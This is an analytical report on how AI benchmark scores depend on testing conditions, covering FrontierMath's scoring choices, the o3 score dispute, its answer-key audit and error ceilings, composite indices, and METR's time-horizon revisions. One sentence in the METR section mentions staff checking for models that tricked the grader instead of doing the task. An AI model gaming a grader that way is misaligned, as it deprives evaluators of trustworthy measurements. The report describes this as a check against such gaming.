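A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it was tested. Testers choose the model version, the prompt, the tools, how much text the model may process, the number of attempts, the grading method and the set of problems. Published scores often leave out some of these choices. The answer key can also contain errors, which can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

Both problems affected FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of them as examples and tests models on the rest.

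### What goes into a score

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt and the limits on the model. The model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and can use 1,000,000 tokens, input and output combined. After 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short program. A grader compares its output with the stored solution, and a model that submits nothing gets no points.

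Changing one condition can change the score substantially. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives these results for Tiers 1–3.

| Condition | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5 from medium to high | 25% to 27% |
| Token budget | GPT-5 from 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 25% to 29% |
| Attempts | GPT-5 from 1 to 32 | 29% to 46% |
| Attempts | ChatGPT Agent from 1 to 16 | 27% to 49% |

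The last two rows use pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. A developer can report a much higher score for the same model by using pass@32 instead of pass@1, but a user would benefit only if they could recognise the right answer among the 32 attempts.

The larger token budget may have helped less than the table suggests. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so removing the limit can directly explain at most 3 of the 4 points. The rest could be chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. When Epoch AI adopted the larger budget in November 2025, it retested only a selection of recent, high-performing models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Older models kept their scores from the old budget, which was one-tenth as large.

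Chance affects scores most on Tier 4, where Epoch AI tested models on 48 problems, each worth about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in OpenAI's web app and six with Epoch AI's evaluation software, but only four of the solved problems were the same.

Web search also affects the results. ChatGPT Agent was the only model in the 2025 comparison that could search the web, and it solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work on one problem. Epoch AI allows such searches, but a model without web access could not have used this shortcut.

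Technical failures can count as wrong answers. Epoch AI could not get a response from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 of 290 problems, even after at least ten more tries on each, and marked them incorrect. The model scored 10%, but would have scored about 11% if Epoch AI had left those problems out.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Other models scored about 2% at the time. Epoch AI ran its own test after o3's release in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025).

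| Condition | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version | Public version |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Evaluation software | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Computation per problem | Not published | Standard token limit |
| Attempts and choice of final answer | Not published | One attempt |

The models were certainly different. ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark and had tested the pre-release version of o3, said that every released version used less compute than that one, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the public version for speed, cost and everyday use.

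The change in the problem set can explain only part of the drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the larger set included all 45 and o3 had failed every added problem, it would still have scored about 16%. No whole number of problems out of 180 gives exactly 25.2%, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs.

Elliot Glazer, then Epoch AI's lead mathematician, gave another part of the explanation in a comment on the 2025 forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. He pointed out that OpenAI's announcements for o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's result for o3 was therefore close to OpenAI's lower figure, while the press had mostly repeated the higher one.

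Glazer did not know exactly how OpenAI produced the higher scores. He suggested some combination of tools, better evaluation software, majority voting among several answers and extreme amounts of compute. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer had seen the model's reasoning in the high-scoring run and described it as extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes. This is evidence that extra compute was one cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap came from each difference.

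OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them. If its models had learned those solutions, they should score higher on those problems than on the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, where OpenAI had the solutions to 28 problems, it solved 25% of those and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results give little reason to suspect leaked solutions in 2026, but they can't rule them out for o3.

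The choice between the two o3 scores changes the apparent pace of progress. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 25% in Epoch AI's original test. A chart that combines this score with OpenAI's figure for o3 shows no progress in eight months. A chart with only Epoch AI's scores shows a rise from 10% to 25% between April and August.

### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI knew from the start that some FrontierMath problems contained errors, but greatly underestimated how many. The launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. By October 2025 Epoch AI was giving its original estimate as 7%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious figure.

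Reviewers appeared to be missing errors. Four months after Epoch AI published the first public example, the 2025 forum post pointed out that a formula in it made no sense. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed and corrected it. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one case the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions or settings of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of a public problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, so their answer did not match the stored one.

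On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
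| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final share was about eight times the launch estimate. A broader definition of an error may explain part of the gap, though Bogaart and colleagues describe the faults as small but critical, so most were probably not just wording problems. A human reviewer can easily miss such a fault in a problem that takes an expert hours or days to solve.

In 2024, Epoch AI described its early estimate of a 1 in 20 error rate as comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, wrongly cites Epoch AI as saying this about the 42% rate.

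Scores rose sharply under version 2, although the models had not changed. The version 1 scores below come mostly from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Digital Applied compiled the version 2 scores of the GPT-5.5 models and Google's AI co-mathematician from a secondary leaderboard. Doroshenko's newsletter lists those of GPT-5.4 Pro, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro's score.

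| Model | Tier | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| AI co-mathematician | 4 | 48% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 37.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 12.5% | 19.5% |

OpenAI reports GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 score as 38.0%, but the model solved 18 of 48 problems, which is 37.5%. Epoch AI had rounded this to 38%, and OpenAI seems to have copied the rounded figure and added a decimal place. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5's score on version 2 as about 75% instead of 72.5%.

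Bogaart and colleagues report that the rankings stayed similar but not identical. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro went from one problem ahead of GPT-5.5 to 14 points behind it. GPT-5.5 Pro overtook Google's AI co-mathematician, which had run on version 1 without the compute limits applied to the other models. With so few problems, chance could explain either change. Claude Fable 5 became the leader on Tier 4, at 88%.

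### The ceiling that wrong answers impose

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's stored answers is wrong, and that a model truly solves a share p of the problems. If the faulty problems are as hard as the others, the model's score is

S = (1 − e)p + eq

where q is the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as the one stored. On a multiple-choice test q can be large. FrontierMath's answers are mostly big numbers or complicated expressions, which Epoch AI designed to give less than a 1% chance of a correct guess, so q is close to zero and

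S ≈ (1 − e)p

Even a perfect model scores only 1 − e, which was about 57% for the original Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4.

The formula fits the scores on Tiers 1–3 well. Multiplying the version 2 scores of GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.573 gives predictions of 47% and 50% on version 1, and the actual scores were 50% and 52%. The actual scores may be slightly higher because some problems were misstated but the intended question was still clear. On Tier 4, the formula is accurate to within about 1 point for three of the five models, but it predicts 48% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 45% for GPT-5.5, each more than 8 points too high. The sampling error on 48 problems is about 7 points, so these two misses are weak evidence against the formula.

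Wrong answers shrink every gain by the same proportion, but they make progress appear to level off because readers expect the maximum to be 100%. The effect is clearer in odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. Odds keep rising as a model approaches a perfect score, and researchers who fit S-shaped curves to benchmark scores in effect work with their logarithm. With e = 0.42:

| True share solved | Score | True odds | Odds from the score |
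|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 29.0% | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 52.2% | 9.0 | 1.09 |
| 99% | 57.4% | 99 | 1.35 |

Raising true accuracy from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%, multiplies the true odds by nine. The odds calculated from the scores rise by a factor of 6.6 for the first gain and 2.7 for the second. Above 90%, most of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the rise from 90% to 99% adds only 5 points to the score even though it removes nine tenths of the model's remaining failures.

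Version 1 also compresses GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro failed one twentieth fewer problems than GPT-5.4 Pro on version 1 of Tiers 1–3 (47.6% versus 50.0%), but almost a third fewer on version 2 (12.3% versus 17.5%).

Epoch AI's 2025 study of repeated attempts probably reached this ceiling. Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts added less, from 5.4 points for the second attempt to 1.5 points for the last 16. All runs of all models together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI also chose ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, without success. It estimated that repeated runs of all these models would solve less than 70% of the problems, and that about 20% were sound but too hard for the models.

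Wrong stored answers would produce the same pattern, because more attempts don't help if the grader rejects the right answer. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 43% of the problems, the same share that had gone unsolved. The match must be partly a coincidence, since the 2025 models surely failed some sound problems and solved some faulty ones as intended. Still, given the faults, the share of problems that were too hard for the models was probably well below 43%.

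By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of the corrected test and GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100%, according to LLM Reference. These scores are evidence that few wrong answers remain in the Tier 4 answer key, unless the AI-assisted review introduced mistakes that the tested models share.

### Mixing versions and judging forecasts

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, Epoch AI calculated version 2 scores for only a selection of older models. Filling the gaps with old scores exaggerates progress. For example, the gain from GPT-5.5 Pro's old score of 39.6% in April 2026 to Fable 5's version 2 score of 88% in June appears to be 48 points, but it is 10 points when both models are scored on version 2.

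LLM Reference mistakenly ranks GPT-5.5 Pro 11th on Tier 4 by its old score of 39.6%, among models with version 2 scores. With its version 2 score of 78.0%, it would have tied for seventh. The 39.6% can't be a version 2 score, because it is 19 of 48 problems and no whole number out of version 2's 41 private problems gives that percentage. The same check supports a doubtful entry for Gemini 4 Argon, which LLM Reference labels as version 2 but traces to a file without "v2" in its name. Its score of 78.0% is 32 of 41, so the label is probably right.

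Scores on Tiers 1–3 have improved at least about 25-fold since launch. The launch scores in November 2024 were under 2% on version 1, and 2% corresponds to about 3.5% on version 2, where Fable 5 scored 87%. Digital Applied calculates a more than fortyfold improvement, but it compares the launch scores with a score of about 88% on Tier 4, which did not exist at launch, and the scores are from different versions.

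Forecasts made before June 2026 referred to version 1, usually without naming it. In October 2025 Epoch AI cited its own projection that models would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. That forecast looks wrong on version 1, where GPT-5.5 Pro reached only 52.4% in April and the ceiling made 70% practically impossible, but right on version 2, where GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed 80%.

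Neither verdict is a fair test of Epoch AI's expectations, because the first counts errors in the answer key against the forecast and the second counts their correction in its favour. A better test is to compare the expected and actual gains in odds. The best score on a single run was 29% when Epoch AI cited the projection, so the expected rise to 70% would have multiplied the odds by 5.7. Dividing 29% by 0.573 gives an estimated true share of 51% for that model, and going from there to Fable 5's 87% in June 2026 multiplied the odds by about 6.5. Epoch AI's expected pace was therefore close to the real one, although both the starting score and the target were on a faulty scale.

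Question writers can avoid the dispute by naming the benchmark version and stating what will happen if someone corrects the benchmark. If they specify only "the FrontierMath score" on a certain date, the version in use on that date is the natural choice. The result then partly measures how well forecasters anticipated the audit.

### Errors and graders in other benchmarks

Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, had similar faults. Researchers who reviewed its 4,428 problems edited 647, or 14.6%, and tagged another 247 as unsuitable for grading by exact answer. If every edit had fixed a fatal error, the original ceiling would have been about 85%. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some edits must have been minor.

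The same researchers tested five models with two AI graders. The choice of grader changed both the models' scores and their ranking. When people checked valid problems on which the graders disagreed, they found that the benchmark's original grader was wrong 96.4% of the time. The graders also disagreed more often on harder problems. This matters for trends because the newest models differ mainly on the hardest problems.

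A benchmark can avoid wrong stored answers by not storing any. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the benchmark needs no solution in advance. Someone could still make a mistake when translating a conjecture into Lean.

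Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, according to Epoch AI (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Epoch AI has since listed 17 of them, or 25%, as solved, counting solutions by anyone and by any method. A chart of both percentages would compare one model on a fixed budget with everyone's combined efforts.

### Composite indices

Composite indices combine many benchmarks, which reduces the influence of any one faulty test. They also allow a series to continue after models have mastered the older tests, but only if the scale stays the same when the tests change.

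Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index works as a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The index combines a model's scores on several tests, each with its own weight. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test with a weight of 10%. If the publisher replaces that test with a harder one with the same weight, and the model scores 40% on it, the index falls by 5 points even though the model hasn't changed. The publisher can keep the rankings valid by rescoring every model on the new tests, but values copied before the change will no longer fit the series.

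The index's tests or weights may have changed in summer 2026. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 10, 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered the index at 64.9 in June. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 scored 60 and Sol 59, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. New tests or weights would explain the drop, but neither outlet gives a reason. A researcher who kept Fable 5's first score would put Sol about 6 points behind instead of 1.

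A developer's scores on its own tests may not be comparable over time either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* warns that scores from earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the company has changed its graders, datasets and policies. It lists newer scores for several older models so that readers can compare them.

If some models have scores under both editions of an index, a researcher can estimate the average difference and shift the older series by that amount. This works well only if the change between editions affects all models' scores about equally. Replacing a mathematics test with a programming test will raise some models' scores and lower others, so no single adjustment can correct for it.

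Epoch AI's ECI avoids much of the problem by estimating the difficulty of each test together with the ability of each model. In simplified form, it uses the same S-shaped curve as the compute estimates from test scores, but with the model's ability a in place of compute and the test's difficulty d as the point where models score 50%:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where e is now the mathematical constant and k is again the steepness. If Epoch AI adds a very hard test, every model gets a low score, and the calculation assigns the test a high difficulty instead of lowering everyone's ability. For this to work, enough models must have taken both old and new tests to put them on one scale.

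Errors in an answer key can still distort ability estimates, because the curve assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. The strongest models scored just above 50% on version 1 of FrontierMath, so the formula would place their ability only slightly above the test's difficulty. Other tests in the index limit this error. Recording version 2 as a separate test, with its own difficulty, would prevent the correction from looking like a sudden gain in ability.

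Old ECI values also change when Epoch AI recalculates them with new data. GPT-5.5 Pro's score has appeared as both 159.4 and 158.9, the latter in a June 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko. Half a point is only about two weeks of progress at 14 points a year, but researchers can easily avoid the error by taking all their values from the same download.

The ECI can keep the same scale when its tests change, but the meaning of a score still depends on which skills the tests cover. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. If Epoch AI added many software tests and few mathematics tests, Fable 5.1 could take the overall lead without any change in either model.

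## METR's time horizons and their revisions

METR's time horizon is a length of time, whereas most benchmarks give a percentage. This makes it easier to picture but harder to measure. The horizon depends on the people METR timed, the tasks it chose and the curve it fitted to the results. Between January and November 2026, METR changed the tasks twice and corrected the curve fitting once. The first change moved some models' horizons by more than half but barely affected the long-run doubling time.

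### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program grades each attempt as a success or a failure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no usable timing, it relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR relied on such estimates for 29% of the tasks.

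METR then runs each AI model on each task, usually six to eight times. Staff check suspicious successes for cases where the model tricked the grader instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the predicted chance of success, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the steepness. In terms of odds, the same curve is a straight line against the logarithm of task length:

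ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Suppose a model solves 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so the line crosses even odds halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes. The model's time horizon is therefore two hours. β is 1 because the odds fall by a factor of 16 as the task length rises by a factor of 16. Real results never lie exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

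METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For the model in the example, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

### What a horizon does not mean

METR explains that the two hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work on its own, and that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so someone who already knew the project could be much quicker.

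A model with a two-hour horizon cannot do everything that a person can do in two hours. In a note on the method's limitations, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. A task also counts as long only if it is a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

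A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

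### Version 1.1

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, tasks that were easy to cheat on, or scoring errors. Scoring errors can reject correct work, as FrontierMath's wrong answers did. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

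| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From version 1.0 to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The FAQ on METR's web page still gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the version 1.0 value. The version 1.1 value is more than an hour longer.

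At the same time, METR switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops. To separate the two effects, METR ran some models on both sets of tasks with both programs. With the old software, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old tasks and 116 on the new ones. Changing the software as well raised it only to 119, so nearly all of the increase came from the tasks.

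On the old tasks alone, the new software had more mixed effects, lowering o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR found evidence that o3 and GPT-4o really did better with the old software, but much of the variation was probably chance. Rerunning a model on the same tasks can evidently change its horizon by a third.

### The regularisation mistake

Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR's fitting program was supposed to maximise the likelihood of the results, but until 3 March 2026 it maximised

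C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The second term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. METR (2026) fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

Flattening a curve moves its 50% point because the test results mainly fix a different part of the curve. Strong models succeed at most tasks, so their results mainly fix the upper part. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. With β = 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through 80% at two hours, it reaches 50% at 9.3 hours. A weak model fails most tasks, so the same flattening lowers its 50% point. If it solves 20% of two-hour tasks, its horizon falls from 30 minutes to 26.

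The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, although it changed the earlier models' 80% horizons more. The mistake had therefore slightly exaggerated growth. For example, a horizon that doubles every 131 days doubles 8.4 times in three years. Lowering only the final value by 20% removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 136 days.

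For Claude Opus 4.5, the two revisions nearly cancelled out. METR first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then raised it to 5 hours 20 minutes in version 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours. Comparing only the first and latest values would suggest that METR had barely changed the estimate.

### Error ranges and the 16-hour limit

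METR estimates its confidence intervals by drawing random samples from the task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. For Opus 4.5, the first 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By October 2026 the estimate had hardly changed, but the interval had narrowed to 2.7 to 10.4 hours, mostly because version 1.1 has more long tasks.

The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is even wider than the first one for Opus 4.5. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, there are few failures from which to estimate its time horizon. In early 2026 METR (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, and the 16-hour limit followed in May.

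In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. Based partly on information Anthropic had shared, METR judged the results consistent with progress roughly on the existing trend.

Kinniment and colleagues extended the range with longer tasks in their November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

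The update also tested models on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a work week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result, and is weak evidence of how well a model would choose a research direction.

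### Has progress accelerated?

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, for models released from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time of about four months comes from version 1.1 and covers only models released since 2023. Faisal and Newsroom America both wrongly attribute the four-month figure to the original chart.

| Models included | Version 1.0: doubling time | Growth per year | Version 1.1: doubling time | Growth per year |
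|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 197 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10x | 89 days | 17x |

The near-identical figures in the first row are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because METR did not retest the oldest models. Its version 1.1 trend since 2019 reuses the version 1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

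Later starting dates give shorter doubling times even within version 1.0, where the tasks are the same, so the apparent acceleration can't come only from the revision. In doublings per year, estimated growth since 2023 is about 26% faster in version 1.1 than in version 1.0. Within version 1.0, estimated growth is 80% faster when measured from 2024 instead of 2019. METR describes the revision's effect as 20% faster progress, but 20% is roughly the fall in the doubling time.

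Estimates from short periods are also unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Five months later, METR's version 1.0 figure for the period since 2024 was 109 days, shorter than either of the yearly estimates. Newer models had come out in the meantime, and the two calculations may also have used different methods to select models or fit the trend.

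Most long tasks lack human timings, so their lengths are estimated, which is another reason for caution. METR's note on limitations credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague, with pointing out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the acceleration in 2025. If the error doubled the newest models' horizons, correcting it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days, measured over two years, to 101 days. Progress would still be much faster than the long-run trend.

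Other measures also show a speed-up. Epoch AI found acceleration in three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth test, WeirdML V2, but that test had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on work that a program can check, so progress may have sped up less on other work. The acceleration on METR's tasks is probably real, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend far beyond such tasks.

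### Fitting other curves

Because METR fits a logistic curve, a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures allows a steeper curve, which shortens the horizon.

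METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same curve steepness for every model. That method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few AI research tasks on which the model did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the model is probably just good at this kind of optimisation problem.

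Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal ratios of human time mean equal steps in difficulty. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that, like the ECI, estimates ability and difficulty together. They let the data determine how difficulty varies with human time, using a single curve for all models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

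The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An AI model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their two statistical models predicted held-out results better than METR's shared-steepness version on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it matters more for the history of the trend than for the newest AI models.

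METR had considered this kind of flexible curve. In its note on limitations, it gave three reasons for not using one. The suite had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, METR wanted a method people could easily understand, and computing its error ranges already took about 300,000 fits. When METR did try flexible curves in March, it fitted a separate one to each model, and they performed no better than the logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think their curve did better because all models share it. Sharing a curve also largely answers the objection about too few tasks, because every model's results help fit it.

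The trend is still exponential in their analysis. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to human time, the rescaled values almost matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore record growth in ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nobody knows whether the straight-line relationship continues for tasks of several weeks, and another flat stretch there would make a large jump in the horizon easy to achieve.

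### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Even random errors of this kind can inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose times METR overestimated.

To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to no noise. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little. METR doesn't place much confidence in the exact number. A simpler test, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

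METR estimates task lengths from successful human attempts only, which biases the horizons downward. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but the attempt isn't counted. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR says it leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If so, the true correction is smaller than that estimate.

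The two corrections could nearly offset each other for the newest models. METR thinks noise might inflate Opus 4.6's horizon enough to justify a cut of 25% to 40%. Combining that with ErnestScribbler's range gives a horizon between 23% lower and 10% higher than the published one. For older models, only the upward correction would matter much, so applying both would make growth look slower.

### How forecasters used the numbers

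The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Such extrapolations often target a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of human work. METR's original trend reached that horizon in 2030. The table below starts instead from Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, using either its published horizon or the noise-adjusted one.

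| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 7 hours 38 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days (since 2019) | February 2028 | June 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | January 2027 | March 2027 |

Lowering the starting value by 36% delays the forecast date by two to four months, while the choice of doubling time changes it by more than a year. Forecasters can therefore tolerate large errors in a single model's horizon but need to state which period their growth rate comes from.

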